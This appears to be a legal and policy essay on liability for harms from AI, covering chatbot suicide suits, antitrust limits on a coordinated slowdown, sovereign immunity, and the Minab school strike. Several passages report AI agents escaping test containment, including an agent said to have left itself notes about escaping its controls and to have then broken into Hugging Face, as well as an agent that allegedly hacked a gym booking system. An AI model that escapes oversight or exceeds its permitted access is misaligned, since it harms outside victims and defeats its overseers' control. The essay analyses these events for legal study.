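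In many states, the family also has to identify a safer design the company could have used. One way to test it would be to replay the conversation many times. Suppose, with invented figures, that the original model encourages self-harm in 400 of 1,000 replays, and a version with an extra safeguard does so in 100. The safeguard prevents three quarters of the dangerous replies, so it would more likely than not have prevented the one the victim received. If the safer version still gave 250 dangerous replies, it would prevent fewer than half, and the family would probably lose, even though the safeguard would have protected many other users. In either case, the family would also have to show that a better reply would have saved the victim's life.

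California's rules are more favorable to plaintiffs. The Raines can argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, a theory that *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes. Or, if they prove that the design caused Adam's death, OpenAI has to show that the design's benefits outweighed its dangers.

Plaintiffs can avoid some of the difficulty by focusing on decisions the company made. Nobody can point to the part of a model that makes it too eager to agree with people, but someone at OpenAI decided which conversations the software should end, and there are probably emails and meeting notes about that decision. This may be why so many claims concern age checks, warnings and rules for handling a crisis.

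AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, make it harder to divide the blame. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. That customer might blame the user, the model's developer, the business that built the agent or the gym with the weak security, and each could blame the others.

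### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and spent several days breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent left itself notes about escaping its controls. The case closely resembles a scenario that van der Merwe and colleagues imagined in 2024, in which a computer worm escapes from a company's safety test.

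Hugging Face was the direct victim. Its losses would include the cost of investigating the attack and repairing its systems. Its customers might also have claims if the agent exposed their files. The table lists the main claims Hugging Face could consider under American law.

| Claim | What Hugging Face would have to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the loss | Courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses |
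| Computer-hacking laws | OpenAI knowingly or intentionally entered the systems without permission | An agent picked the target, and perhaps no employee knew |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activity | The test was highly dangerous even with reasonable care | Better containment might have made it safe |
| Product liability | A defective product caused the loss | OpenAI was testing the agent, not selling it |

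Negligence looks like the most promising claim. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI should have foreseen an escape and guarded against it, but not why the agent attacked. OpenAI ran the agent on systems it controlled, so it should have records of much of what happened. Unlike in the suicide cases, the harm did not depend on a user's decisions.

Strict liability is more plausible here than in most AI cases. Ramakrishnan objects that courts seldom apply the abnormal-danger rule to sellers, but the company testing the agent was using it, not selling it. Still, Hugging Face could not easily argue both negligence and strict liability, because stronger evidence that ordinary precautions would have contained the agent would weaken the claim that the test was dangerous despite reasonable care.

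State attorneys general began acting within weeks. In early August, fifteen Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). The eight states that sued in October also cited the attack, and Iowa made a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of agents.

California, which has a Democratic attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI officials allegedly told investigators the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says that OpenAI removed safeguards from the models it was testing, ignored signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face incident that agents were escaping, and then withheld details from investigators. It also points out that OpenAI had been warning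 about AI-assisted cyberattacks for almost ten years, which makes it harder for the company to call the incident unforeseeable.

OpenAI replies that it published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It also says that every major laboratory has found the same problem. Anthropic's disclosures of similar break-ins support that claim, but a problem being common is not a complete defence, because a court can find a whole industry careless, as the tugboat case of 1932 showed.

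The state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. It wants the company to stop those practices, return money that people lost because of them, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 escapes as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue earns in about three and a half hours.

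The total penalty could be much larger if each misleading statement to the public counted as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each misleading communication about its pelvic mesh implants.

Unlike Weil's punitive damages, neither method charges for the worse accident that might have happened. Suppose, for illustration, that each escape carried a one-in-100,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm from 80 escapes would be $800 million, or 4,000 times the $200,000 penalty. The Hugging Face incident seems to be the kind of near miss Weil had in mind.

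### Lawsuits that ask a judge to stop development

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking a court order rather than damages. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the order would bar further development of the most advanced models, and that the plaintiffs quote the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the order would also cover releasing new models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs consider recursive self-improvement unlawful in itself.

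A court order to stop would work where damages fail, because it would apply before a disaster and regardless of whether the company could afford to pay for the harm. It would also bind all five competitors in the case at once, so none would fall behind the others by obeying. Developers outside the case, including Chinese ones, could continue.

The plaintiffs face serious obstacles. California lets private parties sue under its unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property, and the main harm here has not happened. Nonprofits can sometimes meet this test by showing that they had to spend money responding to the conduct. The companies will probably also argue that California's legislature already decided how to regulate frontier models when it passed SB 53, and chose not to ban them. Even a sympathetic judge would have to define which models were too advanced to develop and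 then supervise some of the world's largest companies. Attorneys are skeptical, according to the headline of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast, Attys Say*.

Some states want narrower orders. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, asked a judge in September to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November. The eight states that sued in October want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that, so such an order could amount to a ban.

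Both requests apply only to OpenAI. If a judge granted either, OpenAI's rivals could use the time to overtake it. OpenAI has similarly said that safety policies should cover "the entire AI industry – not just one company". This argument helps OpenAI as a defendant, but it is also correct about the race.

### New liability laws in Europe and bills in the United States

The European Union has gone further than the United States in changing liability law. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that the EU's new Product Liability Directive will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026. This will settle in Europe whether software counts as a product, which American judges still disagree about, but only for products that reach the market after that date.

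The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case, which would be very useful to a family in the Raines' position. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove the defect or its link to the injury, the court can presume either one once the victim has shown that it is likely.

The directive would not help Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it, and it does not cover property used exclusively for work. Many countries will also let a company escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. An AI developer might use that defence for the unpredictable behaviour that worries Weil most.

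A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier for both individuals and companies to bring negligence claims. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's carelessness caused what its AI system did. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required frontier developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and let the attorney general sue those that did not. Without it, California had to rely on a general law against unfair business practices when it sued OpenAI in 2026.

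Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court. It would also require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits, which would make it easier to sue a Chinese company but not to collect damages from it. Congress has not passed the bill.

Rogue AI agents gave Congress a new reason to act in the autumn of 2026. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Criminal liability could reach executives personally, which would partly solve the problem of companies too poor to pay damages, because executives can be imprisoned whatever their assets. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp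 Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat drafted a bill to make it easier for victims to sue developers. The same day, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for catastrophic risks.

### Whether any of this has slowed the race

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, argues that product liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies. Some evidence from consumer products supports him. Character.AI closed its main service to teenagers, and OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis. Both companies acted before any court had ordered them to pay, which is how supporters of liability say it should work.

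These changes don't necessarily slow frontier development. If each of the twelve plaintiffs in the San Francisco cases won $10 million, OpenAI would owe $120 million. The company could reduce the risk of further claims by improving its crisis responses and age checks while continuing to train its next model.

Florida's lawsuit may be the one exception. After the state asked for its order in September, OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its strongest models until it could add more safeguards, Claims Journal reports. This is the best evidence so far that a lawsuit has affected the pace of frontier AI, but it is weak. OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing series of escapes and had its own reasons to stop. Anthropic, which Florida's motion did not cover, also delayed part of its next training run. The pause may also have helped OpenAI in court, because a judge has less reason to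 restrain a company that has already stopped.

OpenAI's internal records might show whether its lawyers or its safety staff asked for the pause. If the company resumed training without better safeguards soon after a judge rejected Florida's motion, that would suggest the threat of a court order had contributed to the pause.

The Hugging Face cases could influence the race more than the chatbot cases, because they concern how a company tests its models before release. If the courts decide that a careful developer must contain its agents properly before each experiment, every American laboratory will have to spend time on containment. But a company in a hurry might choose to pay $2,500 per escape instead.

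## Whether rival companies may slow down together

Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed some of their training in the autumn of 2026. Each was free to do so, because no law requires a company to build its next model quickly. A company that fears losing its lead while it waits would like its rivals to promise to wait too. But if Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to wait, they might have broken antitrust law, which protects competition between companies.

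### Why an agreement to wait may be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. If three bakeries agreed to bake fewer loaves, a court would condemn the agreement without considering whether their customers would be better off eating less bread.

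*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a joint pause in AI development could violate antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. A safety justification might not make the pause legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

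Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But it could take years of litigation to find out, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. If a jury found that a six-month delay had cost subscribers $1 billion, the companies would owe $3 billion, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of them.

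Competitors have sometimes agreed to hold back improvements the public needed. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

Companies would trust a pause only if it included firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating. Each of these also makes the pause easier to attack in court, because it helps to prove that an agreement exists. Felstead illustrates the problem with a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and the other developers stop work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. The table compares versions of this scheme with other ways of slowing down or cooperating.

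| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Likely effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| One company pauses alone | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may overtake it |
| Companies share safety research and test methods | Usually low | Safer models, but no limit on speed |
| Each company hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Uncertain | Could slow all the companies that take part |
| Companies promise each other to pause | High | Could slow all the companies that take part |
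| A statute makes every developer pause | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Slows every developer the law can reach |

### What companies can already do, and what an exemption would add

Most safety cooperation does not limit anyone's output. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists testing each other's models, reporting incidents and near misses, sharing safety methods, pooling computing power and writing common standards. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, though only on models they had already released. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have kept them from going further.

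Existing laws give companies some protection from antitrust claims when they cooperate. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research and testing under the rule of reason, and can limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses. It does not cover agreements to restrict output. A 2015 law exempts companies that share information about cybersecurity threats, which might cover a warning that AI agents have found a new way out of test environments. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a plan before they carry it out. Miller agrees in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

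In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. In 2026 the two agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance. Such guidance could explain how they would treat a joint pause, but it could not stop private plaintiffs from suing over one.

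An exemption could let companies agree on how fast they develop AI. For example, three developers might promise to wait 60 days after training a model before using it to build the next, and let a shared auditor check that they did. Felstead suggests that Congress amend the joint research act to allow agreements that limit output in response to a specific danger, for a limited time and under outside review. No company would have to join, so a developer that expected to win the race could refuse.

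### The July statement and Amodei's three steps

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

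Six weeks later, Amodei called for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that Amodei feared a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

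Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that now worries him. Today's models give researchers plenty to study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
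2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance could be verified.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI division, responded favourably. Two days after the essay appeared, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier.

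### The government's answer and a lawsuit

By 13 September David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, had told the companies to go ahead and slow down without asking for anything in return. Constantin reports that Sacks accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed an approval process that would replace product liability.

President Trump soon rejected new guardrails. He wrote that AI needed no control except a strong and smart president, and claimed that the government already had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies.

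Some senators had been more receptive. Earlier in the year, they had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence policy bill while it was under negotiation, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Congress had not enacted an exemption when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division on 18 September.

The consumers allege that the four companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and a court order against the agreement. Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked emails or meeting minutes. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other companies' replies as acceptance. They also cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

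The plaintiffs still have to prove that the four companies agreed to slow down. Several executives can support the same idea without promising each other anything, and Lehane's remark could describe joint work on testing as easily as a deal on speed. In November, however, Public Citizen and its allies sued the same companies, along with Meta, for continuing to develop frontier models.

On 21 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the AI companies of warning that they might destroy the world while asking for a "liability shield". *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies "can slow down any time they want to". The administration also dismissed their request for an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

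### Which protections the companies asked for

Bessent's phrase could refer to an antitrust exemption or to a shield against lawsuits over harm. An antitrust exemption would stop customers and competition authorities from suing companies for slowing down together, but a family could still sue over a death, or a business over a break-in. A shield against such lawsuits would remove the reason to be careful that Sacks and Bessent rely on.

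The public requests are for the first kind. The July statement calls for research and international tools. Stan reports that in his essay Amodei sought a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, and in November Amodei wrote that new legislation should not protect companies from liability for careless harm. That contradicts Bessent's account, at least for Anthropic's public position.

AI companies may have asked for more in private. Law360 reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A waiver that covered only conversations would allow much less. It might let engineers compare dangerous test results without letting their employers agree on a date for the next model. Even the broad exemption would cover only antitrust claims.

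### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the government's alternative, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Besides the controls and audits described earlier, the companies promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. Basu reports that Sacks saw the accord as the companies "accepting responsibility", whereas Amodei called it only "a start". Mascellino adds that the accord leaves open whether its measures will become law.

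Meetings about how to test a model are probably lawful, but the president's signature would not protect companies that used the meetings to agree on release dates. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to raise prices. The companies said federal officials had encouraged them, but the Court held that officials could not grant immunity that Congress had not authorised.

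### Whether liability makes an agreement unnecessary

If damages reflect the full risk, Sacks is right that companies can slow down separately. In the earlier example of two firms competing for a $100 billion prize, a firm with $1 trillion to lose does best by staying careful, whatever its rival does. It does not need a promise from the rival, so an antitrust exemption would not make it safer.

The argument fails if each firm can lose only $200 billion. A firm that followed Sacks's advice and stayed careful while its rival cut corners would give up $6 billion to reduce the chance of at least one accident from about 6 to 4 per cent. An agreement that both firms kept would reduce it to 2 per cent and leave both better off than if neither were careful.

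Even Anthropic could pay for only a tiny fraction of the damage from a pandemic, so liability is unlikely to be enough to prevent the disasters that a slowdown is meant to avoid. Product liability would also do little to prevent accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

Bessent is right that the law lets any company slow down, and Anthropic has done so, with delays of two and six weeks. A year's delay would set a company back far more. Felstead quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a better way to decide what to do next.

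### Who would gain from a joint slowdown

Critics suspect that the companies want to protect their profits. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a "ruse". *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) argues that slowing the frontier would be a "moat" around the leading companies.

The suspicion is reasonable, because executives could sincerely believe in the danger and still profit from an agreement to slow down. Suppose, with invented figures, that three companies each spend $40 billion a year training new models, mainly to avoid falling behind one another. If they agreed to train half as often, each could save $20 billion a year while the same customers kept paying for older models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic,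 which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares.

How much the leading company gains from a joint slowdown depends on who has to slow down. A limit on only the most capable models lets companies behind the frontier catch up, so the leader loses part of its advantage, whereas a limit that also holds back smaller companies lets the leader keep its position while giving up less. An antitrust exemption could therefore cover only the most advanced models and forbid the companies to discuss prices or customers, which they have no safety reason to discuss.

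Amodei relies on evaluators inside each company as a safeguard and compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose large fines. An evaluator paid a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk will eventually apply to join them. If the company instead pays evaluators the same as its own staff, they may hesitate to criticise it, as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen did with Enron.

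This is a serious objection to voluntary evaluation, but government supervision could answer much of it. Officials could charge every developer a fee, hire the evaluators themselves and let the exemption lapse unless the evidence of danger justified renewing it. Congress would have to create such a system, and on 1 December Amodei again asked for federal rules covering all frontier companies. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

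## Why courts rarely make governments and their contractors pay

Federal rules of the kind Amodei wants would cover companies. An army that injures someone with AI is harder to hold responsible, because under the rule of sovereign immunity nobody can sue a state without its consent. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that sues government agencies, explains that for much of American history this rule shielded the federal government from liability for what its employees did. An injured person could only ask Congress to pass a special law granting them money.

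### What the United States has agreed to pay for

Congress consented to some lawsuits against the federal government in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. If a federal employee carelessly injures someone while working, the victim can sue the government much as they would sue a private employer. For example, a cyclist hit by a careless mail van driver can win damages this way.

Victims still get less under the Act than they could get from a company. They cannot claim punitive damages or have a jury, and the Supreme Court has ruled that they cannot rely on strict liability. Weil's plan for AI companies relies on both strict liability and punitive damages, so Congress would have to change the Act before the plan could work against a federal agency or a nationalised laboratory. Victims usually cannot sue the responsible employee either, because the government replaces the employee as defendant.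 Businesses are better protected because a separate statute lets them sue the government over a broken contract, as *Tort Claims Against the Government*, a university law text, explains. An AI company can go to court if the army doesn't pay for a system, while a bystander injured by that system may have no claim.

The Act's broadest exception covers policy decisions, which lawyers call discretionary functions. It would probably protect a general's decision to buy an AI system and spend little on testing it, but not an operator's failure to carry out a compulsory check, because the operator had no choice about doing it.

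Courts often struggle to draw this line. In 2017 FBI agents broke into the Atlanta home of Trina Martin, her partner and her young son while looking for a suspect who lived elsewhere. The Institute for Justice, which represents the family, reports that the team leader blamed his GPS device and then threw it away. Insurance paid for the damage to the house, but not for lost wages or the boy's therapy. The Supreme Court revived the family's lawsuit in 2025 and told a lower court to reconsider whether the exception applied. In *C.M. v. United States*, a case about the separation of migrant families at the border, a judge refused to let the government use the exception, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

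The government has a stronger defence in wartime because the Act excludes claims arising from the "combatant activities" of the armed forces. Courts have applied this exclusion to conflicts in which Congress never formally declared war.

The Act also excludes harm that happens in a foreign country, even if the mistake was made in Washington. Alan Gross, an American working on a US-funded project, spent five years in a Cuban prison and argued that officials at home had carelessly failed to protect him. The courts dismissed his claim because he had suffered the harm in Cuba, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Gross v. United States*. Victims would face the same problem if an AI agent that the US military ran from Maryland accidentally cut off power to a hospital in Brazil.

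Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Feres v. United States* (1950), American service members also cannot sue the government for injuries connected with their service, even in peacetime. After one soldier's operation in an army hospital, a later surgeon found a towel marked as army property inside him, but the Court barred his suit. A soldier whose own side's AI-guided drone mistook him for an enemy presumably could not sue either.

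### Secret evidence and foreign governments

A victim who gets past these exceptions may still lose for lack of evidence. The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold documents if disclosing them would endanger national security. The leading case concerned a bomber that crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret equipment. The widows of three civilian engineers asked for the accident report, and the Supreme Court let the Air Force keep it. The report, which became public decades later, contained much more about the aircraft's poor maintenance than about the equipment.

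The privilege can also end a lawsuit against a private company. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed claims that a Boeing subsidiary had planned flights on which the CIA took prisoners to be tortured. The judges thought the company could not defend itself without exposing secrets. A court could dismiss a suit against a company that supplied AI for classified work for the same reason.

Foreign governments have their own immunity. Americans can sue one in a US court only in certain situations, such as a commercial dispute, some injuries inside the United States, or particular acts by a country the US lists as a sponsor of terrorism. In *Hansen v. Islamic Republic of Iran*, service members sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia over Iran's 2020 missile attack on an Iraqi airbase. The court held that Iran was immune because the attack was neither an "extrajudicial killing"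 nor aircraft sabotage, the two categories the plaintiffs had relied on. Courthouse News reports that another judge dismissed claims of torture and maiming by Israeli soldiers because neither the tort exception nor the terrorism exception applied. The claim of an American injured by a Chinese military AI system would also have to fall under one of these narrow exceptions.

### When suppliers share the government's protection

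Working for the government does not by itself make a company immune. The U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) pointed out that a state could enforce its milk prices against a dairy supplying an army base during the Second World War. But suppliers have several defences of their own.

The best known comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward. The contract required it to open that way. The Court held that a military supplier is protected from a claim over a design defect if

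1. the government approved precise specifications,
2. the equipment met them, and
3. the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

A frontier model fits these conditions badly. The army can specify how quickly a model must answer, but nobody can write precise specifications for the billions of numbers that training produces. The defence also does not generally cover stock products, and a model that the army buys in the same form as everybody else is close to one. The defence would be more useful to a developer that had removed a safeguard on written orders from the Pentagon and had warned of the possible consequences. The last condition also gives companies a reason not to look for dangers, since they need to warn only of those they know about. Ramakrishnan has the same worry about tort law in general.

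Courts have also extended the combatant-activities exception to suppliers. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes*, which used the computerised Aegis air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the government and the companies that built Aegis. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both in 1992, reasoning that neither the military nor its suppliers owed a duty of care to people the military attacked in combat.

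Some courts later went further and barred any claim against a contractor working under military command in a war zone. The Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Hencely*. In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative employed by a subcontractor of Fluor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, built a bomb on the base and killed five people with it. The Army blamed Fluor most. Its investigators found that Fluor had let Nayeb borrow tools he did not need and walk around alone for nearly an hour. The explosion permanently disabled Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted Nayeb. Hencely could not sue the government, so he sued Fluor.

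The Court voted six to three to let the claim continue, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct Hencely complained of. Justice Clarence Thomas compared the case with an example from *Boyle*, in which the government orders an air conditioner of a certain power and leaves the details to the manufacturer. The manufacturer can obey both the contract and a state law requiring a safety feature, so it remains liable for omitting that feature.

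Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that a trial would put military decisions before a jury. The Army had cleared Nayeb to work at Bagram although it knew of his past links with the Taliban. Fluor planned to blame the Army for that, and its lawyers might demand secret files and question commanders. An AI case would pose the same serious difficulty, because a jury could not decide whether software or an analyst had caused a mistake without seeing what the analyst knew.

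After *Hencely*, a court has to ask what the military ordered or authorised, which Morrison Foerster's *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026) calls a "conduct-specific inquiry". Contractors are still not liable for everything that happens in a war, but an AI supplier should have more reason to test the parts of its system that the Pentagon left to the supplier's judgement. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) expects contractors to reconsider their risks and prices.

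Contractors can also ask the government to pay any damages. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets agencies promise to cover a defence contractor's losses from "unusually hazardous" risks. If a victim won $1 billion and the contractor had $100 million of insurance, the Treasury could pay the other $900 million. The standard contract terms exclude wilful misconduct by the company's senior managers, but they cover ordinary carelessness.

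The table shows who would bear the cost of an accident under each arrangement.

| Supplier's position | When it applies | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| *Boyle* defence | The supplier followed precise government specifications and gave any necessary warning | Victim |
| Combat defence | The harm came from the military's own decision | Victim |
| Indemnity under Public Law 85-804 | The contract covers the risk | Taxpayers, above any insurance |
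| No protection | The supplier made the dangerous choice itself | Supplier, up to what it can pay |

Victims do much better with an indemnity than with either defence, but in all three cases the supplier has less reason to be careful.

Governments can also help their suppliers in lawsuits unrelated to combat. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the administration supported Elon Musk's AI company in a case about a data centre by telling the court that the military had used the company's model, Grok, in strikes on Iran.

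### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children. *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cites an Iranian count of 168 dead, including 123 children.

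American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran with the help of the Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that Maven combined intelligence from many sources, identified high-priority targets and helped choose weapons. Anthropic's model Claude worked with Maven.

AI's role in the Minab strike is disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the mistake was probably an ordinary human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. They added that Claude helps intelligence officers find points of interest but does not create targets directly. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, however, reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. By September, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames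 AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), an unreleased Pentagon review had found that reliance on Palantir's system, outdated intelligence, and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm all contributed to the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported that month in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

The accounts agree more closely on the intelligence record for the site. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed years earlier that the site had changed, but the note was missed and the military's computer systems did not share information properly. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, also traces the disaster to a record that nobody had adequately updated. If that is right, AI may have carried an old human mistake through the targeting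 process faster than people could check it. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up this type of error if it simply copies what the military already does.

### What a Minab family could claim

A parent who sued the US government under the Tort Claims Act would almost certainly lose, because the strike was a combat operation and the child died in a foreign country. Either fact alone would defeat the claim. The government could also argue that choosing targets is a policy decision.

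Relatives of two Trinidadian men killed by an American strike on a boat in the Caribbean have a somewhat better chance. WBHM's *Families of killed men file first U.S. federal lawsuit* reports that they are relying partly on a 1920 law about deaths on the high seas, which are not part of any foreign country. The Minab families cannot use that law because the school was on land. In the boat case, Just Security's *Can the U.S. Government Be Sued for Wrongful Death* still treats sovereign immunity as an issue the court must settle before considering whether the strike was lawful.

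Plaintiffs have little more chance in courts outside the United States. According to Sputnik, Majid Ansari, an Iranian vice-president, said in November that Iran had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries. European judges will probably find that the United States is immune. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had to respect Germany's immunity even in lawsuits over Nazi war crimes.

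Iranian courts are willing to hear the case, but collecting the money will be difficult. *‘They never came home’* (2026), from the Iranian state media outlet Press TV, describes a first civil hearing in Tehran at which bereaved families gave evidence. Press TV's *Iranian courts demand US pay $290 billion for decades-long hostile actions* (2026) reports an Iranian judicial official's claim that the country's courts have awarded more than $290 billion against the United States. The official said that some of these judgments had been enforced, but Iran can seize only American property within its reach.

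Palantir has no sovereign immunity, so a claim against it would depend largely on whose choice caused the deaths. If the Pentagon ordered software to rank targets without mentioning the age of the information, and Palantir delivered a system that gave no warning when a record was ten years old, the claim might survive because the case would resemble the air conditioner in *Boyle*. The claim would probably fail if the Pentagon had asked Palantir to leave such warnings out, or if the software had worked properly but the military had supplied a wrong record.

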